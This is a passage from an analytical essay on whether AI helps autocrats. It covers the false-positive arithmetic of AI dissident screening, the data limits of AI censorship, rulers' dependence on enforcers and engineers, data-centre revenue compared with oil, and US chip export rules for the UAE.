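| Medium (catches 95%, wrongly flags 2%) | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 21 |
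| High (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 600 | 400 | 999 | 1.7 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian consider an even rarer threat, where only ten people in a million are dangerous. A system that is 99% accurate will probably catch nearly all of them, along with about 10,000 innocent people.

Police officers can check each case before acting, but Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that this sacrifices the speed that made AI attractive. At the medium threshold, the list has 20,930 names. If each name takes an officer a day to check, the whole list would keep 84 officers busy for a year. A police state could spare that many officers for a yearly screening. If the system produced a new list of that length every month, the city would need about 1,000 officers.

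### Would better AI solve the problem?

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is true for a given error rate, but better models could lower that rate. If the system still caught 95% of dissidents but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of other people, it would flag about one innocent person for every dissident it caught.

They could also run everyone on the list through a second system. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 900 dissidents and 400 innocent people would remain on the list. In practice the mistakes would overlap. Both systems may flag a student who reads about a banned protest for an essay.

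Police usually start with people they already suspect rather than the whole population. Perhaps one in ten friends of a known dissident is also a dissident, and among those friends the original system would flag only about one innocent person for every five dissidents. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at finding people the state already suspects, but they consider screening millions of strangers a different kind of task. On these numbers, the two tasks seem to differ in degree, because the police can work outwards from the suspects they have.

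People adapt, which is a better reason to doubt that more compute will help. Once the police treat certain words or movements as warning signs, their opponents start to avoid those words and movements. They use coded language, leave their phones at home or meet in person, while the model is still built to detect their earlier behaviour. Some of what the police want to predict may also be undecided. A person who joins a protest after seeing the neighbours join had no plan for a system to discover. Steven Feldstein's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) notes that opponents can also use AI to organise and expose corruption.

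But the police can adapt too. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes a scenario in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas with months of posting history. The personas win enough trust to get into the private chat groups where activists plan protests. Secret police have long used human informers, but they take time to recruit and may change sides.

The harm that false alarms do to a regime also depends on how it acts on them. People who never learn that they are on a watch list won't protest it. And a government may not mind punishing the innocent if it treats a whole group as suspect and can contain that group's anger. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, count Xinjiang among the places where digital control works as intended. The Chinese government combines biometric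 data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population there.

### What happened in China and Iran

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between tight and loose control, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's health code, which gave people a green, yellow or red status during the Covid pandemic. A red code could confine people to their homes, and some got one by mistake, with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. That November, people in several cities demonstrated against lockdowns, holding up blank sheets of paper so that censors had no words to remove. Beijing announced on 7 December that it would greatly relax its Covid restrictions, while the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters.

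This example supports only part of the argument. The health code was meant to track infection, not dissent, and economic strain also pushed Beijing to change course. The officials in Henan abused the system deliberately, so their case is weak evidence about statistical error. The episode shows that automated control can provoke protest, but the regime survived the protests.

In their assessment for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, which found that public dissent kept rising as digital control expanded. Censorship doesn't resolve grievances such as unpaid wages and seized land, and people can still organise by word of mouth. Carrozza and colleagues suggest that constant surveillance may even make protest more likely by eroding trust in the government.

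They also accept that surveillance may be preventing some protests. A rising number of protests doesn't show how many there would have been without the cameras. Not every protest endangers the regime, because a crowd that wants its wages is easier to satisfy than one that wants the leader to resign.

In Iran, the government installed AI-driven cameras after the 2022 protests to detect women who broke the hijab rules, but women kept defying the rules. The cameras also did not prevent the uprising of January 2026, when millions of people across all 31 provinces joined the country's largest protests since 1979. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to extreme violence, which included live ammunition and foreign Shia militias and may have killed more than 30,000 people. The regime's survival therefore depended on having enough armed men who were willing to shoot.

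### Why repression spoils the data

Even an inaccurate surveillance system can make people obey if they believe it is accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this to Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, an 18th-century prison design in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time. Inmates would behave because the guard might be watching them. A government that exaggerates what its AI can detect gets some of the same obedience without buying more chips, at least until people notice the mistakes.

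People who are afraid to speak hide their anger from the ruler. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell explains that autocrats want both to silence dissent and to know what people really think. Some run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems. When they misjudge the public mood, a minor incident can set off a revolt, as happened in Tunisia before the Arab Spring.

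A censorship model learns from examples of what people write. If people have learned not to criticise the leader, its training data will contain few examples of such criticism, and the model may fail to detect it when it appears. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. His finding is a reason to doubt the historian Yuval Noah Harari's earlier argument that AI could turn the concentration of information from a weakness of dictatorships into an advantage.

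Yang tested the idea with ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. He used a model from a Chinese social media company to score how politically sensitive each post was. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI censored. An earlier abstract of the study, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), adds that accuracy dropped further in crises, when people reveal what they really want. Crises are also when the regime most needs the model.

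By Farrell's account, even large amounts of additional censored text barely improved the model. Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where users could write more freely, made it significantly more accurate. A regime can therefore improve its censorship by collecting what people say in freer countries.

Foreign data has limits, though. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the coded language people use on Weibo or WeChat may not resemble posts on Western platforms. Uncensored Chinese text is also scarcer than the number of Chinese speakers suggests, because more than nine in ten of them live in mainland China, according to Yang (2024) in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*.

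Yang also argues there that more computing power or better algorithms won't be enough to solve the problem. The experiment Farrell describes supports this less directly, since it compared different training data, not different amounts of compute. Newer language models may also get around part of the problem. An open-weight model that a censor downloads may have learned from a lot of uncensored text, so it might recognise a sarcastic attack on the leader without any local examples.

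Censorship is still useful when it is less accurate. Chinese companies already sell censorship systems, including the one that Cao, Li and Yue (2025) analyse in *AI-tocracy*. Yang's finding is more troubling for a ruler who relies on AI to warn him of a revolt than for one who uses it to delete most of the posts he dislikes.

Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that officials, too, distort the data by manipulating any figures that affect their careers. A local official has reason to hide a protest if Beijing rewards stability, and may invent threats if it rewards vigilance. A computer system can then make false reports look precise, and the ruler may trust them more than he would trust the official.

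LFC, a commenter on Farrell's post, doubted that better information matters so much. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without good data on public opinion. LFC cited Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who argue that such regimes last because revolution and civil war gave them a loyal elite and an army closely tied to the party. If they are right, loyalty matters more than information, and a regime with a loyal elite and army can survive being badly informed.

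### Who makes the arrest?

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that even autocrats with excellent surveillance rely on soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders. These enforcers can shirk, disobey or change sides, so even a perfect list of dissidents doesn't guarantee that anyone is imprisoned.

Suppose the system in the earlier example identifies 950 of the city's 1,000 dissidents, but the police act on only half the cases and so arrest 475 people. A perfect system would raise that to 500, while perfectly obedient police would raise it to 950. Once detection is fairly good, the ruler gains much more from loyalty than from better AI.

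AI might also improve loyalty by monitoring the enforcers. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that civil servants have been able to resist abuses because politicians couldn't fully observe them. AI can combine records once kept in separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal.

China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism, as the political scientist Seva Gunitsky recounts in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. It could evidently find misconduct, but those bureaucrats still had enough influence to get the system removed.

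Corruption is also easier to detect than a coup plot. It leaves financial records, and where it is common, false alarms make up a smaller share of the cases flagged. Coup plotters are very few and try to leave no records. A false accusation against a general could give him a reason to start plotting.

Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier also consider whether rulers could replace their subordinates with AI. Autocrats often choose loyal but mediocre officials because capable ones are more dangerous to them, which leaves the country badly governed. AI could give them capable staff with no ambitions. Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters don't exist, need no salary and won't get arrested. AI presenters also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did when she walked onto a live news programme with an anti-war sign after Russia's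 full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia's digital development minister has said AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to run half of federal government operations within two years.

Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace the people whose refusal can stop a ruler, but a ruler could gain from automation long before AI could replace them all. If he needs 100,000 police and trusts only 40,000, he has to employ 60,000 whom he doesn't trust. If AI does enough of the desk work that he needs only 40,000, he can dismiss the rest. So even if the regime-politics view is right that loyalty decides whether a regime lasts, it may underestimate AI, because AI can reduce the number of people who have to be loyal.

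### Depending on engineers instead

Engineers still have to build, maintain and retrain the AI. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and sometimes betrayed them. A ruler usually can't judge the engineers' work, and they could delay an alert for a few hours or switch off a recognition system while a rival moved against him.

When IT specialists began leaving Russia after February 2022, the Kremlin offered tech workers subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted their firms from taxes. Gunitsky takes this as a sign of how much regimes depend on such people. But the privileges went to a whole industry, so they may show only that Russia's economy needed programmers. Engineers also command no troops, so they can deprive a ruler of information but need somebody else to remove him.

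A small group is easier for a ruler to watch and pay well than an entire army, but each member is harder to replace. Most autocracies can't build leading AI systems themselves, so some of the engineers they depend on will work for foreign companies. Gunitsky compares these companies to the foreign guards that Byzantine emperors employed because, as outsiders, the guards had no local allies to plot with. Unlike those guards, an American AI company also answers to the US government.

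A regime may be unable to rely on its AI even if its engineers are loyal. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues that autonomous AI is becoming a source of power that neither law nor the state can hold to account. He thinks authoritarian states are just as exposed to this as democracies. A dictator can't keep AI under control simply by ordering it.

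That comparison explains the worry but doesn't show that it is justified, because for now governments can usually shut down a data centre, which they can't do with the wind. The danger grows as a regime hands over more of its work to AI, because shutting down the AI would then also shut down the police or the tax office. A ruler who uses AI to advise loyal officials runs much less of this risk than one who has replaced them, but he still depends on those officials.

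### Countries that are still becoming autocracies

Carrozza and colleagues think AI helps governments that are still becoming autocratic more than it helps established autocracies. China spent decades building its system of control, which relies on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations as well as AI. Other governments can now buy facial recognition and "safe city" systems ready-made. Carrozza and colleagues mention interest from Myanmar's military government, Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia.

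This seems to conflict with their point about China. If surveillance there depends on so many people, a government that buys only the cameras should get much less control, but it may not need as much. To tilt an election or intimidate a few hundred journalists and opposition organisers, it doesn't have to watch everyone, and it already knows whom it wants to watch. False alarms are a much smaller problem when it is watching so few people. Once a government has connected a facial recognition network to the national identity database, the network is also hard to remove, so the next government will probably inherit it.

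## Whether data centres give rulers an income of their own, as oil does

A ruler who relies on soldiers and police has to pay them, and oil money has paid many of them. Oil seems to have helped autocrats stay in power only once their governments, not foreign companies, collected most of the profits. So whether data centres could help a ruler in the same way depends on how much of the money they make reaches the government of the country where they are located.

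### What one gigawatt earns

A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity. At 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the power company that supplies it receives about $440 million a year.

Real data centres run below full capacity. Epoch AI models an American site with 1 gigawatt of servers and assumes that the servers draw 71% of their capacity on average and that cooling and other overheads add 14% to that. The site would use about 7.1 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, worth $355 million at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, or about $590 million at the model's American price of 8.34 cents.

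The company that rents out the chips takes in far more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month, or close to $24 billion a year per gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of owning and running a gigawatt at about $8.5 billion, including a normal return on the investment. That leaves about $15 billion a year in economic rent.

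Nvidia is paid when it sells the systems. It earns about $25 billion per gigawatt from its Grace Blackwell systems and about $40 billion from the newer Vera Rubin, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026). The table spreads the Grace Blackwell sale over five years and applies a hypothetical 15% host-country tax to the operator's profit.

| Who is paid | Roughly how much a year | What the figure counts |
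|---|---|---|
| Power company | $0.44 billion | Sales, before the cost of fuel and power plants |
| Nvidia | $5 billion | Sales, before the cost of making the systems |
| Cloud operator | $24 billion | Rental income, before $8.5 billion of costs |
| Host's tax office | $2.3 billion | 15% of the operator's remaining $15.5 billion, if the operator declares all of it there |

The rows overlap because the operator pays Nvidia, the power company and the tax office out of its $24 billion. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly customers, who pay the operator and hope to earn more from their own users. Investors expect them to succeed. EnterpriseAM, a business news outlet, reports that Anthropic's existing backers expect it to be valued at $1.5–1.75 trillion when it goes public.

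The operator's profit is the least certain figure. It comes from a Carnegie Endowment model in which customers pay $10 an hour for each GB200, a type of Blackwell system, and rent 70% of the available hours. At half that price, the operator would take in $12 billion and make a profit of $3.5 billion, and the tax would fall to about $500 million. If the servers also lasted only three years, Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly cost would rise to $13 billion and there would be no profit to tax.

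### Compared with oil

Saudi Arabia produces about 9% of the world's crude oil, according to the Middle East Institute (2026). With world output at roughly 80 million barrels a day, that is about 7 million barrels a day, which would sell for around $180 billion a year at $70 a barrel. To earn as much from selling electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the kingdom would have to supply about 400 data centres of 1 gigawatt each. In late 2025, the world's AI data centres had a combined capacity of only tens of gigawatts.

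The Middle East has about 1 gigawatt of data centre capacity, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and another 12 planned, according to industry figures in EnterpriseAM. If developers built all of it and ran it all year, power companies would receive about $6.7 billion, less than 4% of the Saudi oil figure.

Tax could bring in much more than electricity sales. If each of those gigawatts also brought in $2.3 billion a year in tax, the region's governments and power companies would together receive about $42 billion a year. That is a large sum even for the Gulf, and similar revenue would amount to more per person in a country with few people. In a country of 10 million, five one-gigawatt data centres would bring in about $220 per person each year from electricity and over $1,100 from tax. Andersen and Ross found the widest gap in democratisation among countries producing more than $500 of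 oil per person, in 2007 dollars.

Data centres could in principle give a small state an income on the scale of oil, but only if it can tax the operators' profits and those profits stay high. Selling electricity to the operators won't be enough. Newer chips may even reduce the power company's share of data centre spending, since Nvidia's sales per gigawatt of capacity have more than doubled in two generations while each gigawatt still uses the same amount of electricity.

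### How much a host can charge

An operator that dislikes a country's taxes can build somewhere else. In the Carnegie model, which compares ten countries, a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States is worth roughly $10 billion over its lifetime. The same data centre is worth about 3.5% more in the United Arab Emirates, mainly because companies can start running it sooner.

That difference limits how much the UAE can add to its present taxes and prices. If it added more, the company would do better in the United States. For a gigawatt, the difference is $3.5 billion, or about $290 million a year if spread evenly over the model's 12 years. A Gulf oil producer has a far larger margin, because it can sell a barrel for several times what it costs to pump.

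The margin grows when other countries are slow to bring data centres into operation. A one-year delay costs an American data centre about $550 million per 100 megawatts, more than if its electricity price doubled. A government with power ready to connect can therefore charge a premium while other countries have queues. A data centre takes about 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

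But the margin can also disappear quickly. The model's main estimates leave out the recent war between the United States and Iran, during which attacks damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE. Adding a six-month delay, higher building costs and war insurance makes a data centre in the UAE worth 1.7% less than one in the United States, or 7.8% less in a longer war.

Operators might also avoid tax without moving. A cloud company could charge its local subsidiary high prices for software and chips so that most of the profit appeared in another country, much as international oil companies once did with oil.

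### The conditions, one by one

The oil research suggests several conditions under which a resource can support an autocrat. Data centres meet some of them much better than others.

| Condition | Oil in a producing state | Data centres in a host country |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | The state controls the oilfield | The scarcest parts are chips and memory, which foreign companies make |
| Workers needed | Few | Few once the site is running |
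| Who is paid first | The state, since nationalisation | The chipmaker, when it delivers |
| Durability | Unsold oil stays in the ground | Operators replace chips and servers every three to six years |
| Resupply | Parts and new wells | New chips every few years and frequent software updates |
| Ease of seizure | High, once the state could run the fields and find buyers | Easy to occupy, hard to keep earning |

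Gretzinger argues in *The Compute Bloc* that compute is more concentrated than oil ever was, because oil is spread across many countries while a few firms control chipmaking. That is right about chips, but it makes compute less like oil for most rulers, because they have to import the chips for their data centres, while an oil state has oil in its own ground.

In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare the sale of "sovereign" AI to governments with 20th-century oil concessions, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights to a territory's oil. Oil companies paid governments for access to a resource the country already had, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them and sell it to the government. Yew and colleagues think this can still leave the buyer as exposed as the oil states were, because a private company controls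 the technology. But buying compute costs a government money, so it doesn't provide income as granting an oil concession did.

Data centres resemble oil most in how few workers they need. Even the chipmaker Nvidia employs few people for its size, with roughly 40,000 employees and revenue of $96 billion in a single quarter of 2026. A ruler who relied on such an industry for income wouldn't have to bargain with a large workforce. But Nvidia's employees and profits are mostly outside the countries that host its chips.

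To resemble oil income, the money should also come from abroad. The Middle East Institute describes a plan for American firms to sell computing from the Gulf to emerging markets that can't build enough themselves. But the World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, and that 84% of those exports went to high-income countries in 2023. Lower-middle-income countries bought 2% and low-income countries almost nothing. Demand from emerging markets would have to grow enormously before it could support a Gulf state's budget, and under this plan the customers would be paying American firms.

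The clearest difference from oil is that computing time can't be stored. An oil exporter that thinks the price is too low can pump less and sell the oil later, but an hour of computing that nobody buys is lost, and the chip gets older in the meantime. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, finds that AI hardware has to be in nearly constant use to pay for itself. Public bodies and regulated industries don't provide enough demand, so many of Europe's larger independent AI clouds rely on work that the hyperscalers don't have the capacity for. A state-owned cloud in the Gulf could also come to depend on its biggest competitors for business.

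The price of compute may not stay high either. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) reports that compute is becoming a commodity and that new exchanges let buyers compare providers' prices. For now, a chip shortage is keeping prices up. If supply catches up, the operator's $15 billion will shrink most, and the tax will fall with it.

### Territory, owner and chip supplier

Governments often call a data centre "sovereign" because it is on their soil. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), separate three levels that this word tends to blur:

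- **Territory:** how much AI compute a country has within its borders.
- **Owner:** which country the companies that own the data centres come from.
- **Chip supplier:** which country the companies that supply the chips come from.

A country's income from data centres depends on which of these levels it controls. If it only hosts the data centres, it can sell them power and tax them. If its own companies also own them, those companies collect the rental income. If it also has the chip supplier, it gets the share that goes to companies such as Nvidia.

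The researchers counted the facilities of nine large cloud companies. They found 132 cloud regions (clusters of connected data centres) with AI chips in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26, China 22 and the European Union 27. Ownership is much more lopsided, with American companies running 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries host AI regions run by their own companies. Nvidia supplies most of the chips, wherever they are.

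The number of regions is a poor guide to their size. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that its method records which types of chip a region offers but not how many. An earlier count from October 2023, in Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins's *Compute North vs. Compute South*, found more regions with AI chips in China than in the United States, though most of the Chinese ones relied on a chip from 2017. These counts also date quickly. The UAE had three regions at the time, and none of them offered the AI chips in the survey.

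Like Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Lehdonvirta thinks countries with compute could gain the kind of influence that oil producers have had. But a country can have leverage without much income, since it could threaten to switch off a data centre that earns it very little. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that a country may be able to use this leverage only once, because companies will then spread their business elsewhere.

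*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, together worth $360 billion. American companies run 18% of the projects, but these make up 48% of the total value. Domestic operators account for 11% of the value. Among projects that mention AI, the American share of value is 56%.

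Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify an operator for another 36% of the value, partly because many planned projects had not announced one. American companies operate about three-quarters of the rest. The 48% figure counts none of the unidentified value as American, so the true share could be much higher. However, China discloses little about its data centres, which may make the American share look larger than it is. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf's largest agreements with American firms. An operator doesn't always own the site or keep all the profit. Even so, the figures would have to be very wrong for governments to be collecting most of the money from compute, as they do with oil.

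Buying a product with "sovereign" in its name may not make a customer much less dependent on its suppliers. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, studied such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that they give customers more control over where their data and models are, but often shift their dependence rather than end it. In an example from the study reported by CIO Dive, a customer that builds on Nvidia's systems would find it costly to switch to AMD or Intel.

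The United States does best on all three levels, so its government has the best chance of living on this income, but it is still far from doing so. Nvidia keeps nearly three-quarters of its revenue after the direct cost of its products, or about $280 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate. If the government could tax all of that at the federal corporate rate of 21%, it would collect about $60 billion, a little over 1% of its annual revenue of more than $5 trillion. Even if it taxed the hyperscalers' AI profits as well, an American president would depend on ordinary taxpayers.

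### Buying a larger share

Gulf governments know that hosting alone pays poorly, and they are trying to move up to the other levels by investing in them. Saudi Arabia's main vehicle is Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund supports. In Abu Dhabi, G42 and Core42 own and run compute, while MGX, a state-linked fund, invests in AI companies around the world.

A state company that owns the data centre earns the operator's income, not just the power company's, but it must pay for everything up front. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers typically costs $44 billion in capital, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The total is about a quarter of the $180 billion a year that Saudi oil would fetch at $70 a barrel. As the owner, Humain would carry all the risk that prices fall or the chips age faster than expected, and it would need to replace the chips within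 a few years.

MGX has taken another route by buying shares in the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic, which Qatar's sovereign fund is also known to have backed. The size of these stakes is unclear, but no Gulf investor holds 5% of Anthropic, the threshold for disclosure in its filing to go public.

Even a small stake in an AI company can be worth a lot. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 1% of Anthropic would be worth $15 billion, as much as a 1-gigawatt data centre would pay for electricity in 34 years. If the stake gained 5% in a year, it would grow by $750 million, more than the data centre would pay for electricity in that year. Equity doesn't wear out as chips do, and it gives the Gulf states a share of profits made in California.

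But a rising share price doesn't give a ruler cash to pay soldiers. He has to sell shares or wait for dividends, and a fast-growing company may prefer to spend its profits on more compute. The price could also collapse just when he needs the money. A stake below 5% gives him little say in how the company is run, and the American government could freeze it in a dispute. It could do the same to the data centres that Core42 is expanding in New York and Minneapolis, which earn money for an Emirati company but are outside the Emirati state's authority.

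Above all, oil is paying for the Gulf's data centres. AGSI traces the region's sovereign funds to decades of surplus oil and gas revenue, and the Middle East Institute describes the AI investments as a way for these states to keep their position after oil. Compute has given these rulers a place to invest their existing wealth more than a new source of it. A poor dictatorship can't do the same, because it lacks the money to invest.

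Income from AI shares could still matter a great deal to oil states. Andersen, Hamang and Ross found that oil producers became more democratic, relative to other producers, after their output peaked and government revenue fell. A fund that had invested oil money heavily in AI shares could replace some of the lost revenue and ease the pressure on a ruler to democratise. Any profitable investment would do this, so AI shares would prolong oil's political effect further only if they earned more than the fund's other options.

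### Could a ruler simply take the data centres?

A data centre looks even easier to seize than the foreign oil companies' assets that governments took over in the 1970s. It can hold $44 billion of equipment on one fenced site that police could occupy in an afternoon.

Keeping a data centre's income after seizing it would be much harder. A refinery can use a barrel of oil whoever sells it, but a data centre's customers have to trust its operator with their data. Jesse Marks, a consultant who spoke to EnterpriseAM, points out that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. Foreign banks and hospitals would have good reason to leave one that a secret police force had just taken over. They could leave quickly, because a hyperscaler can move work to its other data centres relatively easily.

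The software would get worse too. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, AI systems need frequent updates, so a version running in a local data centre falls behind without continued access to its provider. The data centre would also lose the best closed models when the company running them left. The new owner could switch to open-weight models, but he would be selling a cheaper service to fewer people. He would also have trouble finding replacement parts, because American companies designed the chips in every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify them.

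Suppose a ruler seizes a 1-gigawatt data centre whose chips have three years left, and earns a fifth of what the operator did. He takes in $4.8 billion a year, or about $14 billion before the chips wear out, and has to pay for power and repairs out of that. If he had left the company alone, he would have received about $2.7 billion a year in tax and electricity sales. After a little over five years, that would have earned him more than the seizure, and other companies would still be willing to build there.

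The same numbers make seizure attractive to a ruler who doesn't expect to last five years. This fits Paasha Mahdavi's argument that insecure leaders are the most tempted to nationalise oil. Seizure would also tempt a ruler who wanted the computing power for his police or army and didn't care whether anyone abroad would pay for it.

A more patient ruler could leave the company in charge and raise its taxes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a government finds it easier to negotiate with a company that has already sunk money into the country. That advantage could last for decades with oil, because the wells kept producing, but with data centres it fades as the chips age. Every three to six years the operator must decide whether to replace them at the same site, and if the taxes are too high, it can put the new chips in another country.

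## Whether suppliers can withhold chips: the United Arab Emirates and China

A ruler who wants modern data centres must keep buying new chips, and the supplier-leverage view holds that this need restrains him. The United States has restricted chip sales to both the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and China. The UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies, gets almost all its AI chips from American firms and has few alternatives. China has more, because it makes some of its own chips and its companies also buy smuggled chips and rent others abroad.

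### How the UAE got its chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, it extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through middlemen, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The UAE was included because it was already in a group of countries that BIS restricts over missile technology.

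In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to ration chips worldwide with its AI diffusion rule. Close allies could buy almost without limit, while arms-embargoed countries such as China, Russia and Iran could buy nothing. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), the UAE was in a middle group with India, Israel and Poland. Each country in that group got an allowance, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts at about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027. A company could qualify for more than six times its country's allowance only if it met American compliance standards, which meant reconsidering any business with arms-embargoed countries.

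The Trump administration never enforced the rule. In May 2025, BIS said it would withdraw it, though American companies still needed licences to sell to most of the Middle East, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes. The same month, the American and Emirati governments made a technology agreement. Later that year, Washington allowed Abu Dhabi's G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, EnterpriseAM reports. Each has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, so G42 alone could buy the equivalent of nearly 90,000 H100s, far more than the Biden rule would have allowed the whole country.

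BIS took 14 months to turn the agreement into a standing rule. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in force since 10 July 2026, the UAE joined a group of close American allies, but not every buyer there got the same access:

| Buyer in the UAE | Needs a licence for advanced chips? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None |
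| G42 and Core42 | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI | No | None |
| MGX, the state-linked investment fund | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS approves the company | Not applicable |

G42 and Core42 must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. BIS has not defined what would make them American. June Park, a political economist who spoke to EnterpriseAM, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep the companies' current status than to restructure them.

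The government has more secure access to chips than its flagship companies do. This makes it harder for chip suppliers to restrain rulers, because an exemption lets an army or a security ministry buy chips without asking Washington each time. The exemption doesn't cover contractors, so an agency that used it would have to run the chips itself.

### What Washington wanted in return

American officials wanted above all to keep the chips away from China. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to catch illegal shipments. Park notes that G42 has divested from Huawei. The UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology initiative, in January 2026. In November it was one of nine partners that promised to protect sensitive AI technology, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*.

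BIS also justified the new status by citing the UAE's help in the recent war with Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It is hard to know how much of this the UAE did to get chips, since it had other reasons to do both. An Abu Dhabi investment company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, in a $500 million deal. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals.

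None of the conditions in the July rule concerns how the UAE treats people at home. When a new company applies, BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests and the company's record of complying with export controls. It could count repression as a foreign policy matter, but the rule does not require it to. The rule also makes it easier for the UAE government to buy some goods that BIS restricts for "crime control" reasons, a category that covers police equipment. If the May 2025 agreement contained a promise about surveillance, BIS did not include it in the rule.

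The Biden administration came slightly closer to such a condition. Hughes Hubbard & Reed note that its explanation of the diffusion rule named human rights violations among the possible misuses of AI. But the rule gave the UAE the same chip allowance as Poland, so the UAE's rulers could not have obtained more chips by spying less on their citizens.

### If the exemption ends in April

If BIS lets the exemption lapse on 6 April 2027 and then refuses to license new chips for G42 and Core42, the two companies would keep the chips they already had, which would gradually become outdated. The eight American companies could keep importing new ones, so the country's total compute might still grow, with American companies holding more of it. Government agencies could also keep buying chips. Abu Dhabi would lose much of its chance to own a large AI industry, but its policing would barely be affected.

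Washington could also withdraw the government's exemption. BIS issued the July rule without public consultation, as the law on export controls allows, and could presumably cancel it just as quickly. The UAE would struggle to find another supplier, because AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals as Nvidia. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company can't meet demand even within China and sells only limited amounts abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

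Washington has a great deal of leverage over the UAE, but using it would put American business interests at risk. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia are among the partners building a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that American cloud companies and the Gulf are now locked in to each other. An American government would take that risk for Emirati dissidents only if protecting them were a high priority.

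A more limited threat might be easier to carry out. Saudi Arabia has a licence instead of the UAE's general status, and Park points out that Washington can revoke it for a specific product or user. American officials could then cut off a company that worked for the secret police without stopping the rest of the trade.

A threat to withhold chips also depends on the buyer believing that good behaviour will keep its chip supply secure. In November 2026, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, for reasons unrelated to the host countries' behaviour. A ruler who expects chip supplies to depend on American domestic politics has less reason to make concessions to get them.

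### Four years of controls on China

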